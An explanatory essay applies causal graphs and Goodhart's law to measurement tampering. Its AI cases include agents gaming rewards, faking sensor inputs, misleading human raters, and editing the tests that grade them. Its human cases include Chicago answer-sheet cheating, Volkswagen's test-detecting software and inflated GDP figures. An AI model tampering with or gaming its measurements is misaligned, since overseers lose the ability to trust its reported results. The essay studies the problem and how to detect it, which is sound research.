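# Measurements Downstream of the Goal and the Incentive to Tamper with Them

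## What does it mean for a measurement to lie downstream of the goal?

A measurement lies downstream of a goal when its result is caused partly by how well the goal has been achieved. Exam marks are downstream of what pupils have learned, and a thermometer reading is downstream of the room's temperature. Other things can also affect the result, such as a leaked exam paper or a candle under the thermometer, but this matters little until somebody's success depends on it. That person can then get a good result either by achieving the goal or by manipulating the other influences on the measurement.

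AI safety researchers often illustrate the problem with a diamond in a vault. In the Alignment Research Center's research note *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, cameras watch the diamond and a machine-learning system predicts what they will show over the next hour. If it predicts a picture of a diamond, three possibilities would look the same on screen: the diamond is still there, someone has tampered with the cameras, or a robber has removed the diamond between two frames of video and left a fake that reflects light in the same way.

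Now put an AI system in charge of guarding the vault, and let its success depend on the picture. Four letters cover the situation:

- A, the action: whatever the guarding system does, from locking a door to taping a photograph over a lens.
- V, the goal state: the condition of the world that people actually care about, here whether the diamond is in the vault.
- C, the measuring channel: everything besides V that fixes what the measurement shows, such as the lens, the cable and whatever else stands in front of the camera.
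- M, the measurement: the recorded picture, which V partly causes and by which the owner judges the system.

C includes more than the measuring hardware. ARC also proposes a toy version on a grid, where two cameras report only the colour of whatever is in front of them and a pressure plate under the diamond reports only weight. A robot can push rocks about, and after 200 time steps a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. The robot changes V if it traps the robber. It can instead change C, while every instrument still works perfectly, by arranging for diamond-coloured rocks to end up in front of the cameras and a rock of the right weight on the plate.

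### The graph

A causal graph consists of variables and arrows between them. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly helps determine the value of the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces the idea to the 1920s, and especially to the American biologist Sewall Wright. The variable at the tail of an arrow is the parent, and the one at the head is the child. A variable's descendants are all the variables you can reach from it by following arrows forwards, and "downstream of V" means "a descendant of V". Authors usually rule out loops, as *Graphical Causal Models* does, so a guard who looks at the picture and then acts on it needs separate variables for the earlier picture and the later action.

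In the vault, V and C both point to M, and A can reach both of them:

A → V → M

A → C → M

No arrow leads from M back to V. An owner who sees an empty plinth may call the police and recover the diamond, but that later action affects V only at a later time.

Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside, overriding the value its parents would have given it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as an outside causal process with no essential connection to human action, so a spider spinning its web across the lens counts as one. Seeing a diamond on the screen is evidence about V, but putting an image of one there changes M without changing V.

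An agent is a system that picks actions to bring about some outcome. In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error, that outcome is a high running total of numbers called rewards. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task its designers had in mind. A standard agent maximises the observed reward. When the designers compute that reward from M, M becomes a proxy, a quantity that someone rewards or optimises in place of the goal state.

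### Sensors, programs and people

The physical-sensor case appears in a small grid world from Everitt and colleagues, where the agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The agent sees only four tiles, and the reward function counts the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Each time the agent visits a special tile, a fake diamond is added to its view. The fakes move with the agent, as if taped to its camera lens. The agent gets the highest reward by filling all four visible tiles with fakes and then walking to the goal area. Here V is the number of real diamonds in the goal area, M is the number in view, and C is the state of the lens. This example is constructed, as is another in the same paper, in which a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived and then stops driving.

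Where a program computes the reward, C includes code. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) rebuilds the vault in Python, as a list with the diamond as an object in it. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code. Three checks then measure the greatest shine and the greatest hardness of anything in the vault, and test whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber takes the diamond but a rock of equal hardness stays behind, and the protector has already rewritten the other two checks so that they always return the results a diamond would produce. All three measurements look good even though the diamond is gone. The paper calls this a fake positive, as opposed to a real positive, where the measurements look good and the diamond is still there.

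Ordinary software work provides another example. Suppose a developer trains a code-writing model on whether its code passes unit tests, which are short automatic checks. The goal V is code that does its job on every input, the measurement M is the report that the tests passed, and C includes the test files. If the model can edit those files, its actions A can affect C.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes from machine-learning researchers, describes a stranger case from the dungeon game NetHack. An agent had to find a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere between levels 4 and 9, and the reward program signalled success when the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent. Earlier methods had often failed at this task. The new agent succeeded 40% of the time, but in the runs that revealed its trick, it never left the first level. It hunted for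 a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which made its character hallucinate. During a hallucination, every monster on the screen keeps changing into another, and often one eventually looked like the Oracle. The agent did not alter the reward program. In this case, V is standing beside the real Oracle, M is the success signal, and C includes whether the character is hallucinating.

With a human rater, C covers what the person can see and believes. In a 2017 experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, people watched pairs of video clips of a robot claw and chose the clip that came closer to the goal of grasping an object. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that single angle. V is whether the claw holds the object, M is the rater's choice, and C is the camera angle together with the rater's sense of depth. To fix the problem,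 the researchers changed C by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. The system need not have had any notion of deceiving anyone, because training reinforced whatever the raters preferred and hovering in front of the object takes less skill than gripping it.

The channel extends even further outside a simulator. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Specification gaming* that a reward function is stored on a computer and preferences are in a person's head, so an agent acting in the real world might change either. Their hypothetical traffic system could earn a high score by giving useful directions, or by nudging its users towards destinations that are easier to reach. They accept that an agent in a sandboxed simulator cannot alter its own task specification, but the NetHack agent was in a simulator and could still alter what the reward program read.

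### Proxies upstream of the goal, and beside it

A proxy can be a cause of the goal rather than an effect. The owner of the vault could instead reward the guarding system for every hour the door stays locked. A locked door helps keep the diamond in, so this proxy is a parent of V, and increasing it does some good. But it gives no information about V's other causes, such as a robber tunneling in through the floor while the door stays locked.

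An upstream proxy can also stop working when someone pushes it far enough. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the example of height, which is a cause of wind speed. The relationship changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule learned near the ground is unreliable there.

Other proxies only share a cause with the goal. The textbook example, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, is a barometer. A fall in air pressure lowers the mercury and, shortly afterwards, brings a storm. The mercury predicts the storm but is neither a cause nor an effect of it, and holding the mercury up by hand doesn't change the weather. The same mercury is downstream of the air pressure, so whether a proxy counts as downstream depends on which goal one has in mind.

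Forcing the reading of the barometer or the vault camera does not achieve the goal. But one honest way to get a good picture from the camera is to keep the diamond safe, which affects the picture through V. When a proxy only shares a cause with the goal, changing V does not affect the proxy, so an agent can do well on it without acting on either the goal or the instrument.

Designers can't avoid the problem by using only upstream proxies if they want to know how things turned out. In *goodhart typology via structure function and randomness*, Mateusz describes the ordinary arrangement as a chain from intervention to target to measure, in which one acts upstream of the target to control it and looks downstream to learn its value. A measurement that responds to the loss of the diamond however it happens, whether through the door, through the floor or with the help of a bribed guard, has to be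 an effect of whether the diamond is there, and that effect reaches the observer through some channel.

### Goodhart's law and its causal variant

The general observation behind this is Goodhart's law, commonly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Charles Goodhart's original 1975 remark was about monetary economics. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts how Keith Hoskin reformulated it and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. Campbell's law is a similar observation about social indicators.

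Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the law conflates four mechanisms. In the regressional variant, selecting the highest M also selects for cases where error makes M overstate V. In the extremal variant, the relationship between M and V no longer holds at very high values of M. In the causal variant, the regulator, their word for whoever wants V, intervenes in a way that breaks the relationship. In the adversarial variant, another agent with its own goals breaks it.

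Selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal variants. The causal variant requires an intervention, and Manheim and Garrabrant list three places where the regulator can intervene. The regulator may act on a shared cause, as when a teacher drills general test-taking skills and weakens the correlation between two tests. The regulator may act on a link between the goal and the metric, which in the vault example would mean playing yesterday's film into the cable. Or the regulator may set the metric directly, as when a teacher changes the grades.

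An AI guard that covers the lens does not quite fit that description, because the guard is not the regulator. The closest category in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme is the normal cobra effect, named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. In this category, the regulator offers an incentive tied to the metric, and the agent finds and changes another cause of the metric that the regulator had not observed or had assumed was constant. Manheim and Garrabrant count this as causal Goodhart carried out by an agent. The other cause in their diagram corresponds to C, but they label it with a different letter.

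There is some disagreement about whether this requires anyone to be confused. Mateusz traces all Goodhart problems to misunderstandings of the causal relationships, and treats the causal variant as a mistake about structure, such as acting on something that is not upstream of the target. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the causal variant requires neither uncertainty nor an incorrect understanding, because the action itself changes the relationship (though they also list mistaken understanding and lack of foresight among its sources). Mateusz seems right about a regulator acting alone, because a regulator who wants the diamond safe and understands cameras would not tape a photograph over the lens. The account fits less well when an agent does the work and gets its reward from M. That agent may understand the causal graph correctly and use the photograph because it is the easiest way to get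 the reward, in which case any mistake was the designer's.

### Tampering and gaming a badly written rule

Agents also collect unearned reward while the channel works as intended. The best-known case is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. Researchers rewarded an agent with the game's score, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and hit other boats, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players, according to the account that Dharna and colleagues quote. The score was accurate, but the agent had found a way to hit targets without finishing the race. Normally both result from driving round the course.

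Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, which was again measured accurately, but the robot raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it.

Everitt and colleagues use "tampering" only for inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. In reward-function tampering, the agent interferes with the rule that turns information into reward, or with how that rule is updated. This is called feedback tampering when the rule comes from human judgements and the agent interferes with those judgements. In input tampering, the agent interferes with the information the rule receives. Some changes to this information are harmless, as when a robot turns its head and changes what its camera shows, so they count a change as input tampering only when it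 takes the relationship between the world and the input outside its "intended range of variation". An agent that games a rule goes to states that the rule overvalues, without changing that relationship.

Terminology varies. Krakovna and colleagues treat tampering as one part of specification gaming, and Roger and colleagues do much the same. Reward hacking is a convenient broader term for getting high reward without doing the intended task, whether by tampering or in some other way.

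The distinction affects which repairs work. The block-stacking rule improves if it also requires the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the two blocks to line up. But a stricter rule about how a diamond should look doesn't help against a good photograph of one placed over the camera lens, because the rule is still applied to the photograph.

We cannot tell from the arrows alone which kind of failure has occurred, because flipping the block and covering the lens both raise M without raising V. We also need to know what the designers meant the reading to track. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a picture held in front of a camera. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so its relationship to the full state of the world is unchanged. Only its relationship to the features that matter for the task has broken. By that standard, the hallucinating NetHack agent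 tampered with its input, because the Oracle's symbol normally means that the Oracle is there, and after the yellow mold it did not. One could reply that hallucination is an ordinary part of NetHack and that the fault lay in a rule that failed to check for it.

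## Why does raising a measurement leave the goal unchanged?

A short derivation shows why forcing a downstream measurement leaves the goal as it was, and which assumptions that conclusion needs.

### The derivation

Leave the action A out for a moment, so that the graph is V → M ← C. In a causal graph without loops, the joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor per variable, and each factor is the probability of that variable given its parents. V and C have no parents here, so

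P(V, C, M) = P(V) P(C) P(M | V, C)

Each factor describes one mechanism, and the last one describes how the camera turns the scene and the state of the lens into a picture. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, a paper that dates from 1994, treats an outside action as something that overrules one mechanism and leaves the rest alone. Forcing M to take the value m, written do(M=m), therefore deletes the factor for M:

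P(V, C | do(M=m)) = P(V) P(C)

The probabilities of the different values of C add up to 1, so summing over them leaves

P(V | do(M=m)) = P(V)

On the graph, deleting the factor means erasing the arrows into M. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) proves that overriding a mechanism and erasing the arrows give the same graph in loop-free models, as long as every arrow in the original graph represents a real dependence.

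Tampering more often acts on the channel than on the recorded value. Setting C to c deletes P(C) instead:

P(V, M | do(C=c)) = P(V) P(M | V, c)

Summing over M again leaves P(V). The reading may change greatly, and how much one can still learn from it about the diamond depends on c. A photograph over the lens makes the picture the same whether or not the diamond is there, but if a filter brightens every picture, the picture still varies with V. In the version that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, the goal affects the metric only through a variable between them, so fixing that variable always makes the goal and metric independent.

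Putting A back changes the factors for V and C to P(V | A) and P(C | A), but deleting the factor for M or C still leaves V's distribution unchanged. An action can improve V only through a path to V. Pearl's general rule is that intervening on a variable can affect only its descendants, and V is not a descendant of M or C.

Observing the measurement, unlike raising it, changes what one should believe about V. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the diamond is in the vault. The camera always shows the diamond when it is there, and wrongly shows it 10% of the time when it is gone. Someone who sees a diamond on the screen should raise the probability to about 99%, but someone who has just taped up the photograph should stay at 90%. An owner who doesn't know about the photograph will mistakenly raise the probability to 99%.

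Past records of V and M cannot show whether V causes M or M causes V. *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks* (2013) uses the example of a barometer to point out that prediction doesn't require knowing the causal direction, which matters only when someone intervenes, as by moving the barometer's needle.

### A dog with a barometer

A learning system can also confuse the two calculations. Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a dog in Scotland that likes to go out without a coat in sunshine and with one in rain. The dog cannot see the air pressure, which is equally likely to be high or low. High pressure brings sun 90% of the time, and low pressure brings rain 90% of the time. A barometer is right 90% of the time, but it has a button that sets it to "high". On these numbers, sun follows 82% of the high readings the barometer gives on its own,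 but only 50% of those set by the button.

Ashton trained two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and DQN, on this problem, ten times each. In every run, A2C learned to wait for a high reading and then leave without a coat, while DQN learned to press the button if the reading was low and then leave without a coat. DQN's average reward was 2.05, against 4.15 for A2C. When Ashton let the dog see the pressure directly, neither algorithm used the button.

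Ashton suspects that DQN's memory caused the mistake. DQN learns from a store of past experiences, which did not include whether the dog had pressed the button beforehand, so the store mixed genuine high readings with forced ones. The experiment was a toy problem with small networks and default settings, so it is evidence that learning algorithms can make this mistake, but not that they usually do.

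Pressing the button was a mistake because the dog's reward depended on the actual weather. It would have been the right policy if the reward had depended on the barometer.

### How tampering ruins a good measurement

Let V vary between agents along a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

M = V + t + W

where W is random noise with mean 0 and variance 0.25, and t is whatever the agent adds by tampering. With t = 0, M has variance 1.25 and its correlation with V is 1/√1.25, or 0.89. The best prediction of V from a reading m is 0.8m, so an agent with a reading of 2 has a predicted V of 1.6. But if an agent raises its own reading by 2 through t, the predicted change in its V is zero.

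If every agent adds the same t, the correlation stays at 0.89, and an observer who knows t can subtract it. Differences in t between agents harm the measurement. If t varies with variance 9, independently of V, every agent's V stays the same, but the variance of M rises to 10.25 and the correlation falls to 0.31. A reading 2 above average then predicts a V only about 0.2 above average.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) uses nearly the same equation for people facing a decision rule, such as website owners who want a high search ranking. The rule's designer observes a person's natural behaviour plus gaming. How much a person games depends on their gaming ability and on the weight the designer gives the observation. If everyone has the same gaming ability, the observation reveals natural behaviour exactly. If abilities differ, and people with better natural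 behaviour are no worse at gaming, giving the observation more weight makes it less informative.

In one of their worked cases, a designer who ignores gaming gives the observation a weight of 1. A designer who chooses the weight that fits the data people produce in response to it ends up at about 0.68. The best weight is lower still, about 0.59, even though the data people produce under that weight would seem to justify 0.74. So the 0.89 in the example above is the correlation when agents have no reason to tamper, rather than a fixed property of the instrument.

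### Selecting high readings

Selecting agents who already have high readings differs from raising an agent's reading. Neither changes any agent's V, but selection can find agents whose V is high. Much of the formal work on the strength of Goodhart's law is about selection.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measurement as the goal plus an error that is independent of it. They keep only the top fraction of cases by measurement and ask whether the goal and the measurement are still correlated among those. The answer depends on how common very large errors are:

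- If the goal and the error are both normal, the correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly.
- If the goal is bounded and the error follows an exponential distribution, which has more very large values than a normal one, the average goal stops improving beyond some point but doesn't fall. They call this the weak law.
- If the error has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, so that enormous errors are comparatively common, the correlation among the top cases turns negative. This is the strong law.

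Their rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors is that, with a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. When the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the average goal among cases with M above m keeps growing in proportion to m, even though the correlation between the measurement and the goal within that group goes to zero. The paper calls this benign. For the example above with t = 0, its formula gives the same factor of 0.8. The paper also constructs a bad case, in which the goal has an exponential distribution and a heavy-tailed error tends to be large when the goal is small. In that case, selecting for ever higher measurements drives the average goal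 down to zero, its minimum. The proof covers only one family of distributions, so it doesn't show that this happens with heavy-tailed errors in general.

Neither paper's main theorems account for tampering, but a few tamperers are enough to turn a benign case into a bad one. In the honest population from before, the top 0.1% by M have an average V of about 3.0. If one agent in a thousand adds 20 to its reading, regardless of its V, the top 0.1% consists almost entirely of tamperers, and their average V is 0.

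The same caution applies to experiments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studies what happens to real quality when a system optimises against a reward model, a learned stand-in for the judge whose approval matters. The models tested were too weak to actively manipulate the reward model, and according to the paper, its scaling laws may break down for models that can.

### An agent with a choice

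So far we have taken t as given. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, study agents who choose where to put their effort, like a student who can learn the material, practise tricks specific to the test, or cheat. A simple budget problem shows how this choice affects V.

An agent has 10 units of effort to spend and wants M to be as high as possible. A unit of honest effort raises V and M by 0.5 each. A unit of tampering raises M by g and leaves V unchanged.

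| Return on tampering, g | What the agent does | V | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | works | 5 | 5 |
| 0.49 | works | 5 | 5 |
| 0.51 | tampers | 0 | 5.1 |
| 2 | tampers | 0 | 20 |

Between the second and third rows, the agent gets very slightly better at tampering. V collapses, but anyone who watches only M sees a small improvement. The collapse is abrupt because the returns are linear. If both activities had diminishing returns, the agent would divide its effort and the shift would be gradual. The agent wants the same thing in every row, so its honest work at g = 0.2 is no evidence that it cares about V.

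More capable agents do not always tamper more, because the choice depends on which activity has the larger return. An agent that becomes ten times better at both honest work and tampering, with returns of 5 and 2, still works honestly. For the same reason, a harder task can lead to tampering with no gain in capability. If honest effort returns only 0.1 per unit, a tampering return of g = 0.2 is enough to make the agent tamper.

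The practical difficulty is that data from the first row would show M and V in perfect agreement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a positive correlation in some reference setting does not establish that maximising the proxy maximises the target, and that a proxy needs to be validated under the interventions it will guide. Here that would mean testing M on an agent that benefits from tampering.

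Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a broader result about capability. Their agent knows its environment and exactly maximises a fixed proxy that scores outcomes. They assume that optimising an arbitrary objective would typically leave the world far worse off than ignorant, random behaviour. Under these conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives good outcomes. The theorem covers all kinds of badly specified objectives, so it doesn't show that the damage would come through the measuring channel.

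In the first two rows of the budget problem, a purely downstream measurement leads people to do honest work. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, prove that this can happen in a causal model. They say a decision rule encourages improvement if people's response to it raises the average of the goal, and encourages gaming if it doesn't. In their example, a feature X causes the goal, the goal causes a feature Z, and the rule uses only Z. People still improve if changing X and Z together is easier than changing Z alone.

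But the designer has to know which features are causes. Miller and colleagues also prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering the causal graph, because a method that reliably solved the design problem would also reveal which features are causes. The agents may not know the graph either, and *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) models this possibility.

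### When the graph is different

The derivation fails if the graph leaves out an arrow into V. Mateusz sorts errors in a causal graph into errors of structure (which arrows exist), function (how one variable depends on another) and randomness (how the unobserved influences are distributed). Each kind can be there from the start, appear as the world changes, or result from the intervention itself. On his account, whenever an intervention seems to break a causal graph, the graph was missing something. For example, the vault's owner might draw V → M and forget about C.

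This is a classification, not a theorem. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, a 2025 workshop paper, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi go further and conclude that a model that learns without taking the causal structure into account ends up with a proxy misaligned with the true goal. They distinguish three structures: ordinary confounding, where another variable influences both goal and proxy; a new one they call "mirror confounding"; and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work.

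Sometimes the measurement affects the goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If skill leads people to contribute but contributing teaches them nothing, extra contributions only improve the application. If contributing builds skill, raising the measurement raises the goal too.

Tampering with a measurement can also make the goal less likely, if someone would have acted on the measurement. In the vault, suppose the owner calls the police whenever the screen shows an empty plinth, and the police recover the diamond half the time. With the earlier numbers, an unobstructed camera raises the chance of ending up with the diamond from 90% to 94.5%. Putting a photograph over the lens doesn't affect the diamond directly, but it lowers the chance back to 90% because the owner never calls the police.

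Tampering can also do direct damage. For example, the guard might drill through the vault wall to reach the camera cable and leave a hole that a robber can use. Tampering can also use up what the goal needs. In the last rows of the budget table, V is 0 instead of 5 because the agent spent all its effort on getting the higher reading, even though that reading did no harm in itself. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves an extreme version of this for an agent that can trade some valuable features of the world for others. If the proxy always rewards more of the features it mentions, and the optimisation converges, every feature that the proxy leaves out ends at its minimum.

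Finally, a channel may be only partly open to influence. Tampering might work only some of the time, or shift the reading by an unpredictable amount. In the derivation, an intervention can replace a variable's factor with a probability distribution instead of forcing a single value, as in the general formula in *Causal Structure Learning* (2017). The factor P(V) stays the same either way, so tampering still doesn't change the goal. But a limit on tampering can change what the agent does with the rest of its effort. Suppose that g = 2 but only the first 4 units of tampering have any effect. The agent spends 4 units on tampering and the other 6 on honest work, because more tampering would not raise M. M is then 11 and V is 3.

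## What happens when people can alter the figures by which they are judged?

Like the agent in the budget problem, people whose pay, promotion or survival in office depends on a figure can either do the work or alter the figure. The social psychologist Donald Campbell (1976) argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, a paper on evaluating government programmes, that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to tamper with it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor."

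### Campbell's two claims

Campbell counted two laws here, although people usually quote them as one. The first is that the indicator becomes corrupted, so M no longer tracks V. The second is that the process it measures becomes corrupted, so V itself gets worse.

Campbell's police example shows that altering a figure can make it misleading without affecting the work it measures, or can harm that work too. Some American police departments were judged by their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could raise it by not recording a complaint until they had solved the case, which was hard to check because nobody else kept a record of complaints. This made the rate misleading but didn't change how many cases were solved. Officers could also offer a burglar caught in the act a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries. Campbell cites a 1966 study by Skolnick,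 who believed that many such burglars confessed to crimes they had not committed. False confessions raise the clearance rate, can earn the burglar who confesses to the most crimes the lightest sentence, and presumably end the search for the real culprits.

The work being measured can also get worse while the figures stay accurate. A Soviet nail factory judged by the weight of its output made only its largest nails, and no one had to lie about the weight.

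In Texarkana, an experiment paid private contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to questions from the final test. When an outside evaluator exposed this, they replied that the agreed goal was to raise scores on that one test. In other words, they claimed that M had been V all along. (Drilling pupils on similar questions from other tests is a less clear case.)

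Campbell's example from the Vietnam War shows the risk of choosing an indicator because it is easy to verify. Estimates of enemy casualties had been too large to be credible, so the US military began to count only bodies left on the battlefield. It then used the count to rate battalions, and having bodies to count became a goal in itself. But in a guerrilla war, a body doesn't prove that the dead person was a fighter. Campbell even explains the My Lai massacre this way, though he cites no evidence.

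Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal. It shows that these things happen, but not how often.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

*Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) quantified one kind of falsification. Chicago's public schools gave their pupils a multiple-choice test every May. Here V is what the pupils know, M is their scores, and C includes the answer sheets. School staff had plenty of access to C because they collected the sheets and "cleaned" them of stray pencil marks before sending them to the central office.

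Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs of cheating in test answers from 1993 to 2000. If a teacher alters the answers, the class's scores should jump that year and then stall or fall the next, because the pupils haven't learned more. Careless tampering also leaves unlikely patterns, such as the same run of correct answers to hard questions on many of the answer sheets. In most classes, the two signs were barely related, but the frequency of large swings in scores rose sharply among the classes with the most suspicious answers. From the size of that excess, Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year.

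The true figure is probably higher. When the researchers altered real answer sheets to test their method, it caught only 4% of cases in which they had corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class. When they corrected six answers for half the class, it still caught fewer than 60%.

In spring 2002, the Chicago school system allowed a retest of more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the regular test, under conditions that prevented staff from cheating. The table gives the average gain since the previous spring, in the test's own units. The average gain across all Chicago classrooms on the regular test was 14.3 in reading and 16.9 in maths.

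| Classrooms | Reading, regular test | Reading, retest | Maths, regular test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers, large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers, no large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

The first row matches the causal graph's prediction, since changing the sheets raised M by a lot but the pupils had learned about as much as pupils elsewhere. The second row is more worrying. These classes looked ordinary on the regular test, but their real gains were about half the usual size, so the tampering hid the pupils who most needed someone to notice them. The third row shows that not every excellent result is fraud, since these teachers' gains were almost entirely real.

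Cheating also responded to incentives. From 1996, Chicago put schools on probation if too few pupils reached national norms in reading, and it soon began to hold back pupils who failed to reach a minimum score. By Jacob and Levitt's strictest definition, cheating occurred in about 1.1% of classes on any given subject test. In classes whose earlier scores were one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the rate by about 0.4 percentage points, and the policy of holding pupils back raised it by about 0.65. In classes equally far above average, which had little to fear from either policy, the rate did not change significantly. These effects are large given that, during the period studied, the city had not yet carried out its threat to close and restaff elementary schools on probation.

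Cheating also depended on opportunity. It was about 50% more likely where teachers gave the test to their own pupils, and 65% less likely in mixed-grade classes, where cheating would have required the answers to two different tests.

### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen changed how its cars behaved during testing, rather than altering a record as the Chicago staff did. Its diesel cars contained software that recognised the standard driving pattern of a US emissions test and fully turned on the emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The EPA puts the number of US vehicles with this software at about 590,000, from model years 2009 to 2016. Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges and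 pay a $2.8 billion penalty, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen*.

V is what the cars emit on ordinary roads, M is the laboratory result, and C includes the software that switched the car between modes. Nobody tampered with the laboratory's instruments, which correctly measured the exhaust during the test. The deception relied on the software detecting the test. A retest worked well in Chicago because it took the answer sheets out of the staff's control. Here, a retest with the same driving pattern in the same kind of laboratory would have found nothing, because the software would still have been in the car. Exposing the gap between V and M required either measuring emissions in conditions that the software did not detect as a test or examining the software.

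### Growth figures and night-time light

Sometimes nobody can measure V properly even afterwards, as with a country's economic growth. Here V is actual growth, M is the reported growth in gross domestic product (GDP), and C is the statistical agency with all its sources. Governments usually produce the official figures themselves, and good figures help them stay in power.

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official GDP figures with the light that satellites record at night. Light also increases with economic activity, but a finance ministry can't easily alter the satellite readings. It is a crude measure, and the same amount of light can correspond to different levels of economic activity in different economies. Martinez therefore tested only whether a 1% increase in light goes with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies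 than in democracies.

Research covering 184 countries between 1992 and 2013 suggests that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. In an example from the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the research, true growth of 2% becomes 2.7% in the official figures. An earlier version, Martinez (2018), *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, used fewer countries and years and found an exaggeration of 15% to 30% in the most autocratic regimes.

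This is weaker evidence than the Chicago retest, because it depends on assuming that, without manipulation, light and GDP would be related in the same way under both kinds of government. The economies might instead differ in how they grow or use electricity. Martinez tested several such explanations and found that they did not account for the gap. The best argument for manipulation comes from the earlier version, which split GDP into its parts. The gap appeared in investment and government spending, where statisticians rely on the government's own information, but not in private consumption, exports or imports, which outsiders can partly check through household surveys and trading partners' records. Differences in street lighting would not easily explain that pattern.

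The estimate also takes democracies as its baseline, so the 35% leaves out any exaggeration that autocracies and democracies share. *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (2019) applied the same satellite method to democracies and found that overstated growth tended to come before a rise in the government's popularity. An overstatement of about 1% went with a 0.5% increase in the number of people intending to vote for the incumbent.

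### Photographing teachers in Rajasthan

All these studies detected falsification after it had happened. Two field experiments in India changed the measuring process and recorded what people did next.

The first took place in one-teacher village schools in Rajasthan, run by the charity Seva Mandir. A school closed whenever its teacher was absent, which before the experiment was 44% of the time. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011), in *Incentives Work*, compared 57 randomly chosen schools that received a camera with 56 that did not. In the camera schools, a pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. A day counted if the photos were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children. The camera stamped the date and time on each photo, and heavy tape and a seal covered the buttons that set them. Teachers with cameras earned 500 rupees a month plus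 50 for each valid day beyond the tenth. The others earned a flat 1,000 a month.

V is whether the teacher is in school, M is the pair of photographs, and C includes the camera's clock. Teachers now had a reason to fake the photographs, so the researchers judged the scheme by unannounced monthly visits to every school, which did not affect pay. Over 30 months, the visitors found teachers absent 21% of the time in the camera schools and 42% in the others.

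The visits also show how much the teachers cheated. Visits and camera data agreed on 80% of the 1,337 school days that had both. On 13% of the days, the school was open but the photographs did not count, often because they were less than five hours apart. On the other 7%, the photographs were valid but the visitor found the school closed. In most of those cases, the teacher was there for both photographs but left in the middle of the day. This exploits the gap between two readings without tampering with the camera, and nobody broke a seal.

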